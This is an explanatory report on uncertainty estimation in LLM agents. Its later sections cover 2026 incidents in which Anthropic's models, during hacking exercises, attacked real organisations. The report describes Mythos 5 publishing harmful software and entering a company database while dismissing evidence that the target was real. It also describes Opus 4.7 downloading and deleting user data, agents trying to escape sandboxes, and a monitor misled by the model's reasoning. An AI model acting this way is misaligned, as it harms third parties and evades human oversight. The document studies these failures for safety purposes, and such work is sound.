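The guarantee also assumes that the person answers correctly and that the text given to the model lists every relevant object. If the camera misses the plastic bowl, the text lists only one bowl and gives the system no reason to ask which one the person meant. As in the self-driving pipeline, a stage can't account for uncertainty that the previous stage leaves out.

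### Errors over many steps

Many language models now work as agents. An agent carries out a task through a series of actions, such as searching the web or running code, and reads each result before choosing the next action. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each step right, and one wrong step ruins the task, its chance of completing 100 steps is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. To complete 90% of such tasks, it would need to get about 99.9% of steps right.

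Multiplying the steps' success rates to estimate a task's success rate assumes that errors are independent. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026) illustrate the problem in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* with two steps that both depend on one coin toss. The task succeeds half the time if both steps succeed on heads, but never if one succeeds on heads and the other on tails. Multiplying the two 50% rates gives 25% in both cases.

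An agent that gets 99% of steps right on 100-step tasks could complete anywhere from none to 99% of those tasks. It completes 99% if all the errors occur in the same 1% of tasks, and none if every task contains exactly one error.

Lin and colleagues measured how errors cluster in ALFWorld, a simulated household with a built-in planner that can calculate the remaining distance to the goal. They counted a step as wrong if it increased that distance. For Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, multiplying the average success rates of the first 20 steps gives an expected 49% of runs with no wrong step. The actual share was 62%. For 50 steps, the expected share was 14% and the actual share was 27%. The expected shares were too low because errors tended to occur in the same runs.

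Multiplying an agent's stated confidences can instead overestimate its chance of success. If an agent states 99% confidence in each of 100 steps but has only a 97% chance of being right on each, the product is 37%, while the true chance of getting every step right is below 5% if errors are independent. In another of Lin and colleagues' experiments, a model answered chains of four questions. Its calibration gap was 16 to 20 percentage points on single questions but 36 to 53 points on whole chains.

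KnowNo avoids this multiplication. For each task with several steps, it records the lowest score that any correct option received, and it sets the threshold from these minimums. The 75% target in the sorting test therefore applied to the whole task.

An agent's early mistakes also affect its later steps, because it reads its own previous output. Suppose an agent booking a trip reads "03/04" as 4 March when the traveller meant 3 April. It then finds a flight, a hotel and a hire car for 4 March. Because the bookings all have the same date, later checks may make the agent more confident in the wrong date.

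In ALFWorld, the first wrong step came about a third of the way through the run for Qwen and a fifth of the way for Llama-3.1-8B, another small model. Qwen's average stated confidence in that step was 86%, and Llama's was 84%. In about 60% of these runs, the agent later got as close to the goal as it had been before the error, but only 10% of Qwen's runs and 8% of Llama's succeeded. Some of these tasks were probably hard from the start, so the early error may not have caused every failure.

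### Requests with missing information

Kirchhof and colleagues argue that the division into aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty stops making sense once a system can ask questions. Their example is a user who asks when the first Harry Potter film came out, without naming a country. The uncertainty looks aleatoric because more training can't reveal which country the user means, but it also looks epistemic because a follow-up question could remove it. If the chatbot doesn't ask, the uncertainty becomes irreducible again.

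They also point out that researchers disagree about the definitions of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. Suppose a learner has concluded that a coin either always lands heads or always lands tails. Its epistemic uncertainty is at its maximum by one definition, because the two remaining explanations disagree completely, but close to zero by another, because only two explanations are left. In tests of image classifiers that they cite, estimates of the two kinds of uncertainty had rank correlations of 0.8 to 0.999. The two estimates behaved differently in Kendall and Gal's distance test, so separating them may be useful in some systems and redundant in others.

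Kirchhof and colleagues propose three areas of research instead:

- **Underspecification uncertainty** comes from an unclear task or missing context. If someone tells an agent to delete "the old reports", there may be a 60% chance that they mean last year's and a 40% chance that they mean everything over five years old. An agent that could carry out either instruction almost perfectly would still have only about a 60% chance of deleting the right files if it guessed.
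- **Interactive learning** means choosing follow-up questions that reduce this uncertainty. The agent has to consider whether the user can answer, and how many questions the user will put up with.
- **Output uncertainty** is whatever remains when the agent replies. The agent should describe the competing possibilities in words and indicate which is more likely.

Missing information is common. Kirchhof and colleagues cite a finding that 56% of the test questions in a collection of Google queries were ambiguous. In another study they cite, GPT-3.5 detected ambiguous questions with 57% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. Newer models may do better.

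Lin and colleagues classified 120 papers on the subject and kept the traditional split between kinds of uncertainty because each kind calls for a different action. An agent should ask the user about an ambiguous request but look up a missing fact. They add three sources specific to agents: unreliable tools, errors carried over from earlier steps, and mistaken claims from other agents.

The two positions overlap, since both judge an uncertainty by what could reduce it. Kirchhof and colleagues also accept that a number is better than a sentence when another program has to act on the uncertainty. KnowNo compares numbers to decide whether to ask a person, then presents the remaining options as a question in ordinary language.

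### Whether agents can predict their own failures

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted 165 research questions from the GAIA test and 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, five times each. After every attempt, the researchers asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

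Calibration improved noticeably in the newer models, especially Anthropic's, so their confidence better predicted how often they would succeed overall. But on GAIA, the agents' confidence was no better at distinguishing failures from successes, and for some of the newest models it was worse, so it did not become a better guide to which answers a user should check.

On the airline tasks, withholding the least confident answers worked no better for most models than withholding answers at random. Only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. There were only 26 airline tasks, so a weak signal would be hard to detect. On GAIA, most models were somewhat better than random at choosing which answers to withhold.

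The airline test originally had 50 tasks, but Rabanser and colleagues left out 24 because of errors such as wrong answer keys. Agents looked more overconfident on the full set, partly because the grading counted some correct solutions as failures. A measured calibration gap can therefore come from the test instead of the model.

A rating at the end also comes too late to prevent a harmful action. Lin and colleagues asked for an estimate after every step and compared it with two simpler predictors: the number of steps taken so far and the product of the agent's confidences in those steps. The table gives the AUC of all three, where 0.5 is chance. HotpotQA is a set of questions that require several searches.

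| Test and model | Stated chance of success | Product of step confidences | Number of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-32B | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.56 |
| ALFWorld, Qwen3.5-9B | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| ALFWorld, Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

In ALFWorld, the number of steps an agent took predicted failure better than the agent's own estimate did. Successful runs finished early, while failing ones often continued towards the 50-step limit. Llama's estimates were worse than chance. On HotpotQA, most runs took three steps, so the count was much less informative. Estimates from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a newer and larger model, ranked its HotpotQA runs better than the step count did, but their calibration gap was 25 points, twice that of Qwen2.5-32B on the same questions.

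The gap also changed during the run, which the average does not show. In ALFWorld, Qwen's stated chance of success was 12 points too low over the first ten steps and 42 points too high over the last ten. A supervisor using these estimates would therefore get the least warning about the runs that had lasted longest.

### Combining tool results with the model's uncertainty

An agent's tools provide evidence that doesn't depend on its self-assessment, such as a search that returns nothing new or a program that crashes. *Bayesian Evidence Fusion for Uncertainty Quantification of AI Agents* (Vazhentsev, Mazanov and colleagues, 2026) combines such results with measures of the model's uncertainty. It uses past runs to estimate how often each signal appears in successes and in failures, then adjusts the odds of success by the ratio of those two frequencies.

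Suppose 60% of an agent's runs succeed, so the odds of success are 1.5 to 1. A failed tool check occurs in 20% of successful runs and 50% of failed ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.4. High uncertainty in the final answer occurs in 30% of successful runs and 60% of failed ones, so it multiplies the odds by 0.5. If both occur, the odds fall to 0.3 to 1, or a 23% chance of success.

Multiplying like this counts the same evidence more than once if the signals are correlated. Vazhentsev and colleagues show that, under simple assumptions, treating K correlated steps as independent overstates the evidence by a factor of 1 + (K − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation between steps. With 20 steps and a correlation of 0.3, the factor is 6.7. One version of their method therefore rescales the evidence from earlier steps and treats the length of the run as a separate signal.

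They tested five models in 15 environments, with 80 combinations of model, task and supporting software. They scored each method by how well it ranked failures above successes, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The best predictor depended on the kind of task:

- **Searching for information:** Tool results were more informative than the model's uncertainty. Combining them with stated confidence gave the best average score. On MuSiQue, one of the question sets, this raised the score from 0.32 for stated confidence alone to 0.44.
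- **Coding:** The model's uncertainty was more informative than the tool results, and the best combination scored 0.34 on average.
- **Interactive tasks,** such as customer service and using websites: The version that includes run length scored 0.53. Most measures of the model's uncertainty did worse by themselves than a simple count of steps.

Adding a signal can also make the ranking worse. On one set of search questions, the tool checks didn't record whether a search had found new documents. They ranked runs no better than chance, and combining them with stated confidence scored lower than stated confidence alone.

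The method needed only 30 to 50 past runs to work well, and it usually kept working with a different model or a different set of similar tasks. However, its ranking was close to random when it was transferred between household tasks and software engineering. The combined method needed 10 to 15 labelled runs of the new kind to beat the raw uncertainty scores. An organisation that gives an agent a new type of work should therefore check some of the agent's results before relying on an old failure predictor.

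### Acting on the estimate

Zhang, Choubey and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Quantification*, tried to make agents use their uncertainty during the task. After each step, the agent writes down its confidence and the reason for any doubt, and both stay in its memory for later steps. If confidence falls below a threshold, the agent generates three alternative actions that address the stated doubt. It chooses among them by confidence and agreement and rereads the full history if confidence is still low.

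The table shows the share of tasks completed in ALFWorld and in WebShop, a simulated online shop.

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent | 63.6% | 29.3% |
| Several samples, no stated confidence | 69.5% | 37.1% |
| Confidence kept in memory | 65.7% | 31.4% |
| Reconsidering when unsure | 72.9% | 38.6% |
| Both | 74.3% | 42.9% |

Keeping the confidence in memory added only about two percentage points. Most of the gain came from reconsidering the action, and some of that improvement came from the extra computation, since taking several samples also helped. The full method reduced failures by 29% in ALFWorld and 19% in WebShop.

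Reconsidering sometimes made things worse. In ALFWorld, Zhang and colleagues report that the method corrected 14.3% of the ordinary agent's failures and lost 3.6% of its successes. But the difference between these figures matches the 10.7-point gain only if both are shares of all tasks. Reconsidering also raised confidence more in runs that failed than in runs that succeeded, because the agent sometimes generated reasons to favor a bad plan.

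Stated confidence looks much better in Zhang and colleagues' results than in Lin and colleagues'. For the ordinary agent in ALFWorld, confidence at the last step had an AUC of 0.91, while the lowest confidence from any step in the run had an AUC of only 0.67. One likely reason for the difference between the two studies is that the last step often makes it obvious whether the task is finished, while Lin and colleagues scored every step. Zhang and colleagues also used larger models, and they found that small models are worse at stating useful confidence.

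Asking a person reduced failures more in KnowNo's tests than reconsidering did in these, but the tasks were different. KnowNo's user also knew which bowl they meant, which the robot could not have learned by reconsidering.

Whether an agent should stop depends on how much harm a failure would do as well as how likely it is. Lin and colleagues compare opening the wrong file with emailing the wrong person, which is harder to undo. Suppose each action has a 10% chance of being wrong, and the losses are 1 for asking a question, 2 for opening the wrong file and 100 for emailing the wrong person. The expected loss from acting without asking is 0.2 for the file and 10 for the email, so the agent should ask only before sending the email.

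Asking the user a question also helps only if the answer can change the result. If an agent has a 95% chance of failing because a website is down, asking the user won't help, though stopping may save time. Lin and colleagues therefore recommend estimating how much an intervention would improve the outcome. They note that researchers have not yet agreed on standard ways to estimate or test this.

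## AI agents that misjudged whether their targets were real

In seven test runs in 2026, AI agents that were supposed to attack fictional organisations entered the computer systems of real ones. In the most serious run, evidence that the target was real changed the agent's statements much more than its actions.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) groups the seven runs into four incidents. All were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a target machine and find a hidden piece of information. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. None of the prompts specified which systems the models could attack. The models ran without the safeguards that normally block hacking, because Anthropic wanted to measure what the models could do.

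| Model | Its stated view of the target | What it did | How the run ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Simulated | Published harmful software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
| Internal research model | Simulated, until near the end | Entered an unrelated company's systems | It recognised a real company and stopped |
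| Claude Opus 4.7 (worst of four runs) | Real, but part of the exercise | Downloaded a company's user data and deleted some of it | It lost access |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Part of the exercise | Entered an outside organisation's machine and read personal information | It used up its text allowance |

Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as serious. It has studied the first three incidents in depth.

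### How Mythos 5 read the evidence

Mythos 5 had good reason to assume at first that everything was simulated, since the prompt ruled out internet access and such exercises often include realistic details. To test whether it then interpreted the evidence fairly, Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each result from the run in isolation and asked whether it came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged that 79% of the results pointed to a real system. During the run, Mythos 5 had described about 1% that way, treated 72% as part of the simulation, and ignored the question for the other 27%.

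This difference arises partly because nobody asked Mythos 5 the question during the run. But even if the copies judged all the ignored results to be real, they must still have disagreed with the original about at least half of the total.

The context could justify some of that disagreement. Suppose the prompt left a 1 in 1,000 chance that the internet was real, and each result was twice as likely to come from a real system as from a simulated one. Ten independent results would raise the chance to about 50%, and twenty would raise it to 99.9%. But the results were not independent, because one very good simulation could explain them all. A test that even a good simulation would probably fail would give stronger evidence than another realistic detail, but Mythos 5 never tested its environment systematically after it reached the internet.

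Mythos 5 also mistook evidence that its environment was real for evidence of a simulation. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the model took the year 2026 on the systems' clocks as proof that somebody had staged the environment. When automated security scanners installed the model's software, it treated them as scripted actors.

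Anthropic also paused the run at many points and asked Mythos 5 whether its actions might affect real systems. Soon after choosing its plan, the model acknowledged that they might in up to 88% of its answers. The share fell to about 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the software, around action 1,400. It rose to about 40% after the system condensed the model's history into a summary for the second time. The first summary came just before the fall to zero, so the answers may have depended on what each summary kept.

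Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm more often when the question described the answer as a private note that the operators would not read (27% of answers, compared with 13% of ordinary answers).

### What it did when the evidence changed

To test whether the model's stated belief controlled its actions, Anthropic edited the transcript and let the model continue. When the edit added stronger evidence that the target was real just before Mythos 5 committed to its plan, the share of replays in which the model said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. But it still took actions outside the exercise in about 45% of replays, the same as without the added evidence. In one replay, it wrote that it was looking at either the real thing or a very complete simulation and was "proceeding regardless".

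The agent dropped the original plan every time only when it was told unambiguously that it had reached a live machine on the public internet, not a replica. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to carry out the same plan in 22% of replays.

An instruction to leave alone any system not named in the task also worked, but its effect faded quickly. Mythos 5 stopped in 90% of replays when the instruction was the latest message, and in 40% when it came three turns earlier. Anthropic suspects that the model's own recent actions made it more likely to continue with the plan.

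### What a 5% chance required

In one replay, a researcher asked Mythos 5 for the probability that its target was real, and it answered 5%. When the researcher asked why it was proceeding, the model called the 5% a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1–2% or less.

Suppose abandoning the exercise has a loss of 1 and attacking a real organisation has a loss of 1,000. Under the expected-cost rule, the model should go ahead only if the chance that the target is real is below 0.1%. Going ahead has an expected loss of 50 at 5% and 10 at 1%, so lowering the estimate did not justify continuing. At 5%, going ahead would make sense only if attacking a real organisation were less than 20 times as bad as abandoning the exercise.

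Mythos 5 argued in partial defence that its next step was only to register an account, and it promised to stop if it met an identity check that looked genuine. Small, harmless steps can be reasonable under uncertainty, especially if they reveal more about the situation. But this works only if the agent reconsiders before the harmful step, and in the original run Mythos 5 published the software without reconsidering.

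This exchange was fairly typical. When Mythos 5 assigned some chance to real harm and Anthropic asked why it was continuing, its answer reverted to certainty in 56% of cases. It stopped or limited its actions in only 7%.

### Three separate faults

Mythos 5 had a biased estimate, failed to gather evidence, and made decisions that ignored its estimate. A formula from Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, helps to separate these faults. It compares an agent's choice with what the agent could have achieved by knowing the truth:

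expected regret = belief–action gap + value of perfect information.

The belief–action gap is how much worse the agent's chosen action is than the best available action, both judged by the agent's own estimate. The value of perfect information is how much the expected result of that best action would improve if the agent could learn the truth before choosing.

With the losses above and a 5% chance that the target is real, going ahead has an expected loss of 50 and stopping has a loss of 1. An agent that knew whether the target was real would stop only when it was, for an average loss of 0.05. The total regret of going ahead is therefore 49.95, of which 49 comes from ignoring the 5% estimate and 0.95 is the value of perfect information.

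If the model instead estimated the chance at 0.01%, going ahead would be the right choice by that estimate, and the gap would be zero. Any error would then be in the estimate itself, which the formula does not check. Anthropic therefore needed the separate test with the copies to detect bias.

The third fault may also help explain the second. An agent willing to stop has a good reason to test its environment, because a reliable test would let it finish the exercise in the 95% of cases where the target is simulated, but an agent that will go ahead whatever the result gains nothing from testing. Anthropic found five places where Mythos 5 noted that its next step would work whether the environment was real or simulated, though none of these steps was harmful.

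Okcu and colleagues found a similar gap in a much simpler setting, where a small open model had to navigate a grid. In three of the cases they examined, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked one direction and then chose that direction. Reasoning before each move reduced the average gap from 0.47 to 0.27, even though the researchers' estimate of the model's beliefs became less certain.

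### The model that stopped

Anthropic considers the internal research model about as capable as Mythos 5. When its assigned target shut down, the model wrote about 50,000 tokens while testing whether the internet it could reach was real, then wrongly concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the whole internet. During the run, it judged 31% of the evidence it gathered to be signs of a real system, while copies of the model judged 66% of the same evidence that way.

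Much later, the model recognised the name of a real company, said the company was outside the exercise and stopped. This was partly luck, since the model stopped in only 5.5% of replays when Anthropic reran up to ten actions from that point. If the model had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, half of such runs would end within about 120 actions. But if the same reasoning kept the model going each time, some runs might never stop.

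A firm belief did control this model's actions. The model always stopped when Anthropic inserted a statement into its reasoning that the target was real, and never stopped when the inserted statement was that the internet was simulated.

When Anthropic changed the instructions to offer a command for ending the task without penalty if the environment had failed, the model abandoned the task in every replay within four turns of discovering that its target was down. The early version of Opus 4.6 had tried to abort its task eight times, but a configuration error prevented the command from working.

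Opus 4.7 was uncertain about whether it had permission, rather than whether the company was real. It answered 89% of the time that the company was real, but also answered 75% of the time that it had authorisation. When Anthropic asked it to divide its probability among three explanations, it assigned an average of 25% to the explanation that the company was real and unrelated to the exercise. With the losses above, going ahead at that probability has an expected loss of 250.

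More evidence that the company was real barely reduced how often Opus 4.7 engaged with the company's system, from 69% of replays to 67%. A notice that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and nearly all of that engagement was only reading. A direct instruction from the operator cut it to zero. When Anthropic asked who had authorised the attack and whether the authorisation covered a real company's system, Opus 4.7 conceded every time that it had no permission. It raised the question unprompted in only 1.5% of replays.

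### Why Anthropic changed its account

In July, Anthropic had described the first three incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment (the models' tendency to act as intended). The models had received false information about internet access, and Anthropic argued that they had perhaps reasonably mistaken real systems for simulated ones. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model had stopped.

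By the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) listed motivated reasoning and recklessness as causes alongside the operational failure. In September, the company wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs based only on their statements. New tests had weakened both of its July arguments, because copies of the models read the evidence more accurately and the newest model rarely stopped when Anthropic replayed the decision.

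Anthropic believes that none of the incidents would have happened if the exercises had been cut off from the internet as intended. Its August guidance also recommends writing "You should not access the internet" in prompts instead of "You do not have internet access". A false claim about the environment can distort how a model interprets everything that follows. An instruction applies whether or not the model thinks it is in a simulation, so the model can follow it without judging correctly whether its environment is real.

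Anthropic's methods can't determine what Mythos 5 believed. Slightly rewording a question changed the answers. The edited transcripts may have looked unnatural, and the replays started partway through a run, so the model may have been continuing earlier bad behaviour. Other AI models graded most of the results, so Anthropic trusts comparisons between conditions more than the absolute percentages.

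Anthropic also used a tool that translates a model's internal activations into text. In 19% of the 234 actions where Mythos 5 called its environment simulated, the tool's output indicated that the environment was real. But the tool can invent explanations, and Anthropic regards this evidence as weak. The company found no sign that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of being misleading.

### Tests by the UK's AI Security Institute

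Anthropic was investigating its own product, so outside evidence is especially valuable. In August, the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) reported a separate incident from 122 runs of one security exercise. In ten runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, and Mythos 5 was responsible for 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) notes that the institute had deliberately enabled internet access, so an accidental connection can't explain this case.

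In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the worst run in a simulation. They added facts to the model's summary of its earlier work to show that its target, a software maintainer, was a real person unconnected to the exercise. After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be harmful and outside the exercise, but it still attacked in every replay even after 16. When the summary also contained a section explicitly telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 replays.

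All the clearly invalid arguments that the researchers identified in Mythos 5's reasoning favoured a simulated maintainer, whereas random mistakes should sometimes have favoured a real one. For example, the model often inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a settings file for an AI coding assistant. A human who uses such an assistant would have the same file, so it should not change the odds.

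Five other models, two of them from OpenAI, also frequently attacked in situations where they said an attack would harm real people. This result depended partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found clear evidence of a gap between the models' answers and actions in just three models, all from Anthropic.

### Newer models and outside monitoring

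Anthropic also built new simulated exercises to compare its models. In the first, the only solution lay outside the permitted systems. In the second, the model could finish its task only by probing or breaking out of its sandbox, the isolated environment it ran in.

| Model | Took a severely harmful action | Tried to leave its sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
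| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

The two newer models did much better, but the figures in the first column are hard to interpret because both models took severely harmful actions only after stating, correctly this time, that their environment was simulated. Good results can be hard to interpret too. Järviniemi and colleagues saw no attacks from the still newer Opus 5.5, but they think this may be partly because it suspected that someone was testing its alignment.

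Some of the improvement probably comes from training on impossible tasks that reward the model only for accepting failure, much as a scoring rule can make it worthwhile for a chatbot to decline a question. Anthropic left early versions of these tasks out of Mythos 5's final training, partly because employees found the model more usable without them, and now calls this a mistake. On a 1-to-10 scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, a version trained with more of these tasks averaged about 2.8, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

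Mythos 5's false certainty that its environment was simulated also misled one of Anthropic's monitors, which reviews transcripts after a run. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the model's actions when the transcripts included the model's reasoning, and about 50% when that reasoning was removed.

Anthropic has given METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, access to the transcripts and its staff for an initial eight weeks. METR does not appear to have published its findings by early December 2026. METR's separate October report, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), relied solely on Anthropic's August risk report, so it is not an independent check of the tests described here.
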